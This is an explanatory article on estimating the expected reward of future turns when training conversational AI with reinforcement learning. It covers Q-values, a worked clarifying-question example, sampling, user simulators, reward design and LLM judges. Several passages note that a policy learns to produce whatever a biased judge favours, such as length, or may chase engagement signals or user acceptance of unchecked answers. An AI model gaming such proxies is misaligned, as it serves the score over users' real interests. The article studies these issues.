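# Estimating the expected reward of future dialogue turns when training conversational AI

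## What is the expected reward over the rest of a conversation?

The expected reward over the rest of a conversation is the average score that the finished conversation would get, across all the ways it could continue after a given message from the assistant. A conversational AI system such as ChatGPT writes one message at a time, but how much the user benefits depends on how the conversation turns out. Researchers who train such systems therefore estimate this average to decide which messages the system should send more often.

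Conversational AI systems run on large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A model first learns to predict text from very large collections of it. Later training shapes how the model behaves towards users. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards.

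Researchers applied reinforcement learning to dialogue well before large language models existed. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) argued that designing a dialogue system is an optimisation problem. They wrote that, with some assumptions about probabilities and costs, any such system becomes a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making choices in sequence under uncertainty. An algorithm can then use data to look for the best strategy. Systems of that period chose from a short list of actions, such as an utterance or a database query, using a compact summary of the dialogue so far. A language model can reply with any text, but almost the same formal description applies.

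### A conversation as a decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, random transitions between states, and a reward. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) models a conversation as one of these processes. The state is the transcript up to and including the user's latest message, and the action is the assistant's whole reply, whatever its length. The transition is random because nobody can predict exactly what the user will write next. The next state is the old transcript followed by the reply and the user's new message. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. After the last turn, the whole conversation receives one score, the conversation-level reward. The policy is the language model in training, which defines a probability distribution over replies given the transcript.

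The word "Markov" means that what happens next may depend only on the current state and action. A short summary of a dialogue can violate this condition, because the user may react to something the summary left out. The full transcript contains everything either side has written.

The state does not include the user's hidden goal, which is what the user wants from the conversation and which the assistant sees only in part. Two people can therefore type the same request, want different things, and be in the same state from the assistant's perspective. The difference in their goals shows up later as randomness in what the user writes next and in how the conversation scores.

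The reward can come at whichever turn the desired outcome occurs. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, model an assistant at Meta that suggests messages for a business to send to its customers. The reward is 1 when the customer states an intention the business wants, such as buying, and 0 at every other turn. The conversation ends then, or when either side stops responding. They multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each turn that passes, so a sale in three turns counts for more than the same sale in ten.

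### Q-value, state value and advantage

Let $s$ be a state, $a$ a reply, $\pi$ the policy and $R$ the conversation-level reward. The Q-value of the reply is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R \mid \text{reply } a \text{ in state } s, \text{ then follow } \pi \text{ to the end}\,\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything still unknown: the user's hidden goal, the user's future messages and the policy's future replies. The superscript matters because the same reply can have a higher expected reward under a policy that follows it up well.

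The state value is the average Q-value over the replies that the policy would give at that point, and the advantage is a reply's Q-value minus the state value:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Training mostly uses the advantage rather than the Q-value. Some requests are so easy that the conversation goes well whatever the assistant does, so a high Q-value there is weak evidence that the reply was good. A positive advantage means that the reply has a higher expected reward than the policy's average reply at the same point in the conversation.

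### A worked example

Suppose a user asks when the football season starts. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, use the word "football" to illustrate ambiguity, since it can mean the American game or soccer. Let the two meanings be equally likely, and let a right final answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. (The numbers here are invented.)

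The assistant can pick a meaning and answer at once. The conversation then ends, and the answer is right with probability 0.5, so the Q-value of answering is 0.5.

Or it can ask which game the user means. With probability 0.8 the user gives an informative answer, and the assistant's next reply is then right with probability 0.9. With probability 0.2 the user's answer does not help and the assistant is back to guessing. Either way the delay costs 0.1. That leaves four possible endings:

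| After the question | Final answer | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative reply | Right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Informative reply | Wrong | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | −0.1 | −0.008 |
| Unhelpful reply | Right | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| Unhelpful reply | Wrong | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | −0.1 | −0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.72, which is the Q-value of asking. The Q-value of answering is 0.5. Suppose a policy asks one time in ten. Its state value is 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.522, so the advantage is 0.198 for asking and −0.022 for answering. If training makes the policy ask more often, the state value rises towards 0.72 and the advantage of asking shrinks towards zero.

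Asking is not always better than guessing. If users gave informative answers less than a quarter of the time, guessing would have the higher expected reward. Assuming soccer is also better than asking once more than 77.5% of users mean soccer. The better choice also depends on the policy's skill. If the policy were right only 60% of the time after an informative answer, asking would have an expected reward of 0.48, and guessing would be better, even with the same user and question.

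Four endings fit in a table. A real conversation has far too many to list, so in practice researchers have to estimate Q-values.

### What a score for one reply misses

If we score the question by itself, on whether it gives the user the right answer, it gets 0, while the guess averages 0.5. Training on those scores would teach the model to guess.

Ordinary training from human feedback largely ignores the rest of the conversation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well on the reward model without drifting too far from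 where it started. In a dialogue, the transcript so far serves as the prompt. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a one-step decision process that ends with the reply, so nothing the user writes afterwards can change the score.

A rater could look ahead to what the user would probably say next. The score for one reply would then be an estimate of the Q-value, and the objection would be much weaker. Shani and colleagues think looking ahead is very hard, because the value of a question depends on both how the user reacts and how the assistant uses that reaction. They also give the example of a seller who opens with a high price, which looks like a mistake on that turn but may be part of a good strategy. Zhang and colleagues speculate that models so often guessed because raters prefer complete but presumptuous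 answers to questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, add that replies can each score well and still produce a poor result. For example, a model can draft a good introduction and a good conclusion that do not fit together in the same article.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on three small open models. They trained each model to respond to a factual query with a clarifying question, then had it write six candidate questions per query. One version of the training ranked the candidates with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Another version continued the conversation after each question with simulated users, who each wanted a particular answer, and ranked the question by how many of them got that answer. Both versions used the same candidates and training method. The scores below measure how well the final answers on 1,960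 test queries matched what the users wanted (answer F1, where 100 is perfect).

| Model | Before preference training | Ranked by single-reply reward model | Ranked by later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by outcome scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ranking by the reward model, which on Llama 3 did slightly worse than no preference training. But only the outcome ranking used the correct answers, so some of the gain may come from better information about correctness rather than from looking ahead.

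A second experiment let the model choose between asking and answering. On Llama 2, its choices agreed with human labels of which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, barely above a random baseline's 52.1%. A separate classifier, trained to predict when a question was needed, agreed 59.0% of the time, but its choices led to slightly worse final answers (23.9 against 24.3). The gap is small, but it fits the example above, since asking about an ambiguous query is not worthwhile if the model cannot make good use of the reply.

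The closest published work to the football example is RegretBench, a test built from ambiguous queries and introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). For each query, the benchmark picks one of the possible meanings at random, all equally likely, and a language model plays the user. A conversation earns 1 if the assistant settles on the right meaning, minus penalties for message length and useless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right meaning 84% of the time and had the highest average reward, 0.66. GPT-4.1 earned nearly the same reward and found the right meaning 79% of the time. K2-Think V2 found it 74% of the time but spent about four turns per conversation asking questions, and its average reward was −4.24.

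Ta and colleagues also measured how far each model fell short of a reference strategy, on a scale where 0 matches the reference and 1 is no better than the best immediate answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.56, so it achieved less than half of the possible gain from asking good questions. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.75 with cooperative users and 1.00 with users who contradicted themselves. Asking those users questions gained it nothing overall, as expected from the arithmetic when informative answers become rare.

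Papers disagree about whether assistants still ask too few clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) calls clarifying behaviour scarce in practice, while Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Is That Clear?* that assistants ask more and more. In their experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions, clarifying questions made participants more satisfied, but participants also spent less time checking the answers that followed and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. This does not affect the football example, which rewards only correct answers. But if a developer used the user's acceptance as the reward, asking would get a higher Q-value partly because users checked the answers less.

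### From scores to model updates

Three algorithms do most of the work of turning scores into changes in a language model.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for simulated robots and video games. PPO samples actions from the current policy and estimates the advantage of each, usually with the help of a second network that predicts the state value. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Large changes tend to wreck the policy, so a clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round of updates.

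Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as described by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. It makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen reference copy of the model. This requires neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group average replaces PPO's second network, which is typically about as large as the policy. *MIMESIS* (2026) applies GRPO to groups of complete conversations with a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's messages.

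All three work with scores for whole conversations as well as for single replies, but comparing just one conversation per reply can favor the worse reply. In the football example, suppose a developer builds DPO pairs by sampling one conversation that starts with the guess and another that starts with the question, then marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The guess wins whenever it is right, because 1 beats 0.9, and also when both conversations end in a wrong answer, because 0 beats −0.1. It therefore wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18, or 59% of the pairs. The model would learn to guess, although asking is worth 0.72 on average and guessing 0.5. The developer would have to sample several continuations of the conversation after each reply and average their scores before deciding which reply to prefer.

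With Q-values as the scores, training one reply at a time is enough to improve the whole conversation. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any new policy whose replies have, in every state, an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's replies, using the old policy's Q-values. Suppose the new policy writes the first reply and the old policy writes the rest. By assumption, the expected reward does not fall. It also does not fall if the new policy writes the second reply too, and so on to the end of the conversation. They acknowledge that this is a standard result in reinforcement learning. For dialogue, it means developers can keep their existing single-reply training software and replace only the score. However, the guarantee assumes true Q-values, and developers only have estimates.

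## Why can it not be computed exactly?

To compute a Q-value exactly, we would have to repeat the football calculation for every way a real conversation could continue. The table would be far too long, and several of the numbers in it are unknown.

Let $g$ be the user's hidden goal, $u_t$ the user's $t$-th future message, $a_t$ the policy's reply to it, and $s_t$ the transcript up to and including $u_t$. The calculation starts from the current transcript and the reply in question, so $s_0 = s$ and $a_0 = a$. If the conversation lasts at most $T$ more turns, then

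$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s) \sum_{u_1} P(u_1 \mid s_0, a_0, g) \sum_{a_1} \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \cdots \sum_{u_T} P(u_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, g) \sum_{a_T} \pi(a_T \mid s_T)\; R(s_T, a_T, g).$$

If a conversation ends early, the remaining messages count as blank. Each part of the formula causes a problem. The sums over messages have too many terms to compute. Nobody knows the probabilities $P$ for real users, or which goal a particular user has. The reward $R$ has no formula when it stands for something like satisfaction, and $\pi$ changes throughout training.

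### Too many continuations

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the user's next message is 20 tokens long. The message can take $50{,}000^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{94}$. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{36}$. A 200-token reply has about $10^{940}$ possible forms. The counts multiply with each message, so three more exchanges, each with a 20-token message and a 200-token reply, could go about $10^{3100}$ different ways.

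Most conversations are short. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, limit their simulated conversations to five turns, which covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. Short conversations help little with exact computation, though, because it is impossible to list every form that even one message could take.

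Dynamic programming, a standard way to solve Markov decision processes, can handle a huge number of paths because different paths often lead to the same state. It computes the value of that state once and reuses it for every path that gets there. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, compare the costs of predicting an event $K$ steps ahead when each step has $V$ possible outcomes. The cost grows as $K V^2$ in a Markov chain, where only the latest outcome matters, but as $V^{K-1}$ in a language model, where the whole history matters.

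When the state is the full transcript, two conversations that differ by even one word remain different states until the end, so dynamic programming cannot reuse values computed for one in evaluating the other.

### When exact calculation works

Older dialogue systems could use dynamic programming because their designers kept the number of states small. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes NJFun, a telephone system that asked users for an activity, a place and a time of day, then searched a database of things to do in New Jersey. The paper calls the full transcript an "obvious but impractical choice" of state. NJFun instead used seven features, such as which item the system was asking about and the speech recogniser's confidence, and only 62 combinations of their values could occur.

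In 42 of those states the system had two options, such as asking an open or a narrow question, or confirming what it had heard or moving on. That allows $2^{42}$ strategies, about 4.4 trillion. To learn how users responded, Singh and colleagues had 54 people call a version that chose between the options at random. This produced 311 complete dialogues. They counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used the proportions as transition probabilities. They could then solve

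$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

by starting with rough values and recalculating until they stopped changing. One pass through all the states takes fewer than 6,500 multiplications. The result is the value of each action when the system makes the best choice at every later step.

The best strategy was to open with a broad question, ask narrower ones if the system had to ask again, and mostly confirm answers when the recogniser's confidence was low. Twenty-one new people then tried it in 124 dialogues. They completed 64% of their tasks, compared with 52% with random choices (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

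The calculation was exact, but only for the estimated model of users. With a reward of 1 for a completed task and −1 for a failure, the model predicted an average of 0.534 for the chosen strategy, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks, but the real average was 0.274. Part of the gap probably comes from the selection, because the strategy with the highest predicted reward among trillions is likely to be one whose value the model overestimates. The model's predictions were reasonable in general, since across 1,000 randomly generated strategies they correlated with the average rewards in the training dialogues that happened to follow each strategy.

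### Why sampling can still work

Nearly all of the $10^{94}$ possible messages are gibberish that no user would send. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on WildChat to write the user's side of a conversation. Given a short description of what the user wanted, it predicted real users' messages with a perplexity of 4.33, which is equivalent to choosing among 4.33 equally likely options at each token. That gives effectively about $4.33^{20}$, or 5 trillion, different 20-token messages. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the model's perplexity without a description of the goal was 14.92. That gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ messages, still a negligible fraction of $10^{94}$.

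The assistant's replies are even more predictable. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has at each token. Training a model to be a helpful assistant typically cut this number to between a half and a fifth of its previous value, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. If it stayed at 1.2 for 200 tokens, there would effectively be about $7 \times 10^{15}$ replies rather than $10^{940}$.

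Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a generated text gets longer, its log-perplexity almost always approaches the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the distributions the model drew its tokens from. Texts that meet this condition form a "typical set", which is a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts.

Five trillion messages are still too many to list. Instead, we can sample a few continuations from a language model, score them and average the scores. The model often writes probable continuations and almost never writes gibberish. If we picked messages uniformly at random from all $10^{94}$, we would almost never draw one that a user might send.

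The number of samples we need depends on how much the scores vary and how precise the answer must be, not on how many continuations are possible. In the same way, an opinion poll of a large country does not need more respondents than a poll of a small one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, use this fact to choose actions in problems with any number of states, even infinitely many. They point out that a small sample may represent what could happen next very poorly and still give a good estimate of the average.

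The computation their method needs grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, because it tries every action at every future step to find the best one. Estimating a Q-value for a given policy does not require this search, because the policy writes one reply per turn. Sampling a continuation therefore takes no more computation than finishing one conversation. The estimate still has sampling error, and a few continuations will usually miss a rare outcome, even a very harmful one.

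We could instead add up only the most probable continuations, but for the probability of an event this gives only a lower bound, because it leaves out every less likely path. Boyd and colleagues tested this method and got better estimates by steering the sampling towards sequences that contain the event, then correcting for the bias this introduces. When they used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how soon a sentence would end, steered sampling had a sixth of the variance of plain sampling for the same amount of computation.

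### What more computing power cannot supply

The numbers above describe models of users, but the formula calls for the probabilities of real users' messages, which researchers can only estimate from recorded conversations. Computing power helps them learn more from those records. Naous and colleagues' model with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 4.33 on WildChat, compared with 7.78 for one with 1 billion. But the larger model's perplexity rose to 7.42 on PRISM, even with a description of the goal.

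Records also contain only people's responses to the assistants of the time. According to Suh and colleagues, the version of WildChat they trained on covers conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. If a new policy asks a kind of question that those assistants never asked, the records do not show how users would answer.

Developers could try the new policy with real people, but Wu and colleagues consider collecting several continuations per reply this way too costly during training. More fundamentally, once someone has read a clarifying question, we cannot find out how that person would have reacted to a guess instead. As Gao and colleagues point out, a language model can restart from the same transcript as often as needed, which is a large part of the appeal of user simulators. *MIMESIS* keeps its simulator fixed while it trains the assistant, so the expected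 reward has a definite value, but only for simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones.

The user's goal is also missing from the transcript. Researchers describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which the system keeps a probability for each thing it cannot see. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) uses one model for how the user's intention changes and another for what a user with a given intention does next. In the football example, suppose the user mentions a "match", and that 60% of people asking about soccer would use this word but only 10% of those asking about the American game. The probability of soccer then rises from 50% to $0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05)$, or 86%. (These numbers are invented too.)

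That example has only two possible goals, but the users of a general assistant can want almost anything, so there is no list of goals to sum over, let alone a probability for each. Even for the narrower dialogue systems of their day, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) describe exact calculation with POMDPs as computationally intractable in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Suh and colleagues get their goals by having a language model read real conversations and summarise what each user wanted. The simulator and the judges see this summary, but the assistant does not. The summary is unlikely to include a goal that the user never revealed.

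Even with a realistic set of goals, the estimate has to average over all of them. Wu and colleagues define the expected reward of a reply for one particular goal. If a simulated user wants soccer, guessing soccer always earns 1, compared with 0.72 for asking, but the same guess earns 0 if the user wants American football. Asking beats guessing only when the training data contain both kinds of user and the estimate averages over them.

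The reward itself can also be hard to measure. Singh and colleagues could calculate theirs from the system's logs because they had assigned the tasks and knew the right answers. People completed more tasks with the learned strategy, but none of their five average ratings of the system changed significantly. Agreement that they would use it regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. A faster computer would have found the same strategy, because the calculation did not include whether people liked the system. For essay feedback or tutoring, even the right answer may be unclear, and what a student has learned may show only in a test weeks later. In such cases, developers have to use a substitute, such as a score from a language model.

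### A value that changes during training

Even if researchers solved all these problems, they would have to repeat the calculation throughout training. The formula contains $\pi$ at every future turn, so an update that changes how the policy handles later turns also changes the value of what it writes now. In the football example, asking was worth less than guessing for a policy that used the answers poorly, so estimates from early in training could lead the policy to guess even after it has learned to use the answers well enough to make asking the better choice. NJFun did not have this problem because its equation directly gives the values under the best strategy.

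To keep the estimates up to date as the policy changes, Gao and colleagues generate new conversations with the current policy in every round of training. These conversations are called on-policy data. Keeping each update small also helps, because the latest estimates then stay roughly right for longer.

A network that predicts values also has to keep up with the policy as it changes. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) points out that such a network usually learns from data produced by many past policies, with no labels showing which policy produced which data, so old policies can distort its predictions. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a predictor updated throughout training stayed about equally accurate. Its predictions were compared every 40 steps with the average of eight fresh attempts at each prompt.

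Another option is to give the predictor information about the policy. In *$V_0$*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the predictor a list of problems the policy recently attempted, with whether it solved each one. They measured how well the predictor identified which new problems the policy would solve, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.64 for a conventional value network. Over the whole of training, the scores were closer, at 0.88 and 0.83. The method predicts success only from the opening prompt, so it does not yet give values partway through a conversation.

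| Obstacle | Does more computing power help? | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Too many continuations | Yes, it pays for more samples | Average a few sampled continuations, or train a network to predict the average |
| Unknown probabilities of users' messages | A little, by fitting existing records better | A user simulator, or recorded conversations |
| Hidden goals | Not without knowing what users want | Simulated users with varied goals, often inferred from real conversations |
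| No formula for the reward | No | A measurable substitute, such as task success or an LLM judge's score |
| The policy keeps changing | Yes, it pays for repeated estimates | New estimates from on-policy data, with small updates in between |

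## How can a whole conversation be given a score?

The Q-value formula needs a reward $R$ for every finished conversation. In the football example we could check the answer because we knew which game the user meant. Developers often have no such check, so they record what users do, compare the result with a known good one, or ask people or language models which conversations are better.

### Recorded outcomes

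A recorded outcome is something that happens during or after the conversation, such as a purchase, a solved task or a user coming back the next day. The assistant at Meta described earlier earns its reward when a customer states an intention to buy. Shani and colleagues use a test environment in which the model plays a car dealer and the reward is the sale price. Nobody has to read the transcript to calculate these rewards. However, they reflect only what the developer records, and a high price is good for the dealer rather than the buyer.

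Some outcomes also take a long time to arrive. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted more users of Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, to be active 30 days after their first conversation. To avoid waiting a month for each result, they trained a small reward model to predict two signals from the chat logs: whether the user kept writing after a reply, and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The chatbot, which did not itself learn from the rewards, then wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

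They tested three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would continue gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so it is uncertain whether the combined version did better than the second. Outcomes also depend on more than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. People may also keep returning to a chatbot that is bad for them, a risk discussed in a later section.

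### Reference answers and rubrics

If a conversation is supposed to produce something, developers can compare the final product with a reference answer. In Wu and colleagues' work, simulated users ask for help writing an article. The researchers then extract the last version from the transcript and compare it with a real published article using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. For programming, they run tests on the final code, and for mathematics, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare conversations) checks the final solution.

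Comparing the result with a reference works best when there is one right answer. BLEU would give a low score to a good article that shares few phrases with the reference. The comparison also doesn't measure how the conversation went, so an assistant that needed twenty irritating questions scores as well as one that needed two.

An LLM judge can score a conversation without a reference answer, usually by following a rubric, a written list of criteria. Suh and colleagues have two open models read each finished conversation and score it with a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores.

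Other rubrics consist of yes-or-no items. In *CM2* (2026), which trains assistants to use software tools, each turn has its own checklist, whose item weights add up to 1. A turn's score is the total weight of the items it meets, and the conversation's reward is the average over its turns. If a two-turn conversation meets every item in the first turn and items worth 0.4 in the second, its reward is 0.7. A checklist makes it easy to see why a conversation lost points, but it misses anything its writers did not think of. The average also counts every turn equally, so an assistant that does everything right for nine turns and then fails completely in the tenth, when it should deliver the result, still gets 0.9.

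Suh and colleagues show the user's hidden goal to the judges but not to the policy. Suppose a user who means soccer asks when the football season starts, and the assistant gives the correct date for American football. The answer looks good from the transcript alone, but a judge that knows the user's goal can mark it wrong.

If the policy were given the goal too, it would answer about soccer immediately and have no reason to learn to ask. It would then do badly with real users, who do not summarize what they want. Developers need the reward only during training, so they can calculate it using information that the assistant will not have later. But real conversations come without a known goal, so a judge that scores them has to infer what the user wanted from what the user wrote.

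### Learning from comparisons

Developers can also collect judgements about which of two conversations is better, from people or from another model, and train a reward model to predict them. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each conversation $C$ a single score $r(C)$ and assumes that the probability of preferring conversation $A$ to conversation $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

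$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If the scores are equal, each conversation wins half the time. If $A$ scores 1 point higher, it wins 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the scores as hidden strengths that people's choices reflect with some noise. To learn them, developers take a language model, replace its text output with a single number, and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The same method works for single replies and whole conversations, with only the input text changed.

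The available data mostly cover single replies, though. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that in widely used collections, the two conversations in a pair typically differ only in the last turn. A reward model trained on such pairs gets little training in detecting, for example, that the assistant has gradually drifted away from an early instruction. They therefore generated pairs by having a simulated user and assistant continue the same opening twice, once with instructions altered to make the assistant's replies worse. They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 existing ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

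To test it, they used the reward model to choose the best of several candidate replies at each turn of three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those chosen with a reward model trained without the extra pairs. But Gemini had also written the extra pairs, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the reward model to Gemini's preferences.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent every set of preferences. Suppose three people compare a short conversation, a friendly one and a thorough one. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

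- short, friendly, thorough
- friendly, thorough, short
- thorough, short, friendly

Two of the three people prefer short to friendly, two prefer friendly to thorough, and two prefer thorough to short. No set of scores can reproduce this, because short would have to score higher than friendly, friendly higher than thorough, and thorough higher than short. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best when it gives all three the same score and predicts a tie for every pair.

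Shani and colleagues avoid this problem with a preference model, which takes two whole conversations and directly outputs the probability that one is better. The only requirement is that the two probabilities for a pair add up to 1. A conversation's reward is how often it would beat conversations from a comparison policy. In the example, the short conversation scores 2/3 against a policy that always produces the friendly one, but only 1/3 against a policy that always produces the thorough one. Since scores depend on the comparison policy, their training algorithm, MTPO, searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

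Comparisons also take more computation. A model has to make 28 judgements to compare every pair in a group of eight conversations, but only eight to score each conversation separately.

### A composite reward

Developers often combine several kinds of score. Wu and colleagues use

$$R = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J.$$

The task score $S$ compares the final product with the reference answer. $N$ is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. The total penalty cannot exceed 1, so that length does not outweigh everything else. $J$ is an LLM judge's score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as how interactive the assistant was.

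Suppose two users both want to know when the soccer season starts. In one conversation the assistant asks which game the user means and then answers correctly, which takes 200 tokens in total and gets 0.9 from the judge. In the other the assistant guesses soccer and answers at once, which takes 80 tokens and gets 0.5. The task score is 1 in both. (These numbers are again invented.)

| Penalty per token ($\lambda$) | Asking | Guessing | Higher reward |
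|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 − 0.20 + 0.9 = 1.70 | 1 − 0.08 + 0.5 = 1.42 | Asking |
| 0.005 | 1 − 1.00 + 0.9 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.40 + 0.5 = 1.10 | Guessing |
| 0.01 | 1 − 1.00 + 0.9 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.80 + 0.5 = 0.70 | Asking |

Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.005 reverses the ranking. Raising it to 0.01 restores the original order, because the longer conversation has already reached the cap and the shorter one has not. A developer who raises the penalty to get shorter conversations can therefore end up rewarding longer ones.

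Conversations of realistic length can reach the cap too. Before training, Wu and colleagues' model wrote an average of 2,490 tokens per conversation when helping with documents and 3,400 when helping with mathematics. With a $\lambda$ of 0.0005, the penalty would reach its cap at 2,000 tokens, so cutting a conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,500 would not reduce the penalty.

The formula can also rank a wrong answer above a right one, because the task score is worth at most 1 point, but the penalty and the judge's score together can change the total by 2. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, a correct answer that takes 1,000 tokens and gets 0.2 from the judge has a reward of 0.2, while a wrong guess that takes 80 tokens and gets 0.5 from the judge has a reward of 0.42.

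### How accurate are the judges?

Judges agree with people fairly well on whether the assistant completed a task and less well on how good the conversation was. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, measures this agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for five aspects of dialogue quality. The two kinds of score ranked the assistants very differently, with a correlation of 0.23. A high score for dialogue quality is therefore weak evidence that the assistant did what the user asked.

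*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants that talk with a user, compares a judge's ratings with people's on 360 conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The judge was better at comparing whole systems. When people's ratings differed significantly between two systems, the judge agreed on which was more coherent 84.3% of the time. Comparing systems averages over many conversations, so random errors tend to cancel. Training also does this and can tolerate random errors, but if a judge consistently favours something irrelevant, the policy will learn to produce it.

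Length is one such feature. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested four open models with up to about 30 billion parameters as judges. One dataset contained 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who rated them afterwards. The best judge's scores correlated at 0.32 with these ratings. When comparing the most and least successful conversations, judges were right up to 94.3% of the time, but choosing the longer conversation was right 83.2% of the time. For less extreme pairs, the best judge was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for choosing the longer one.

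The other set contained 200 phone-style conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. People compared how well the agents had completed the task. They usually preferred the shorter conversation, and always choosing it matched the majority 65.0% of the time. The judges matched the majority between 38% and 65% of the time, while individual people agreed with the other raters 84.2% of the time. Larger models may well do better, but the results show why a fixed penalty for length, as in the composite formula, suits only some conversations.

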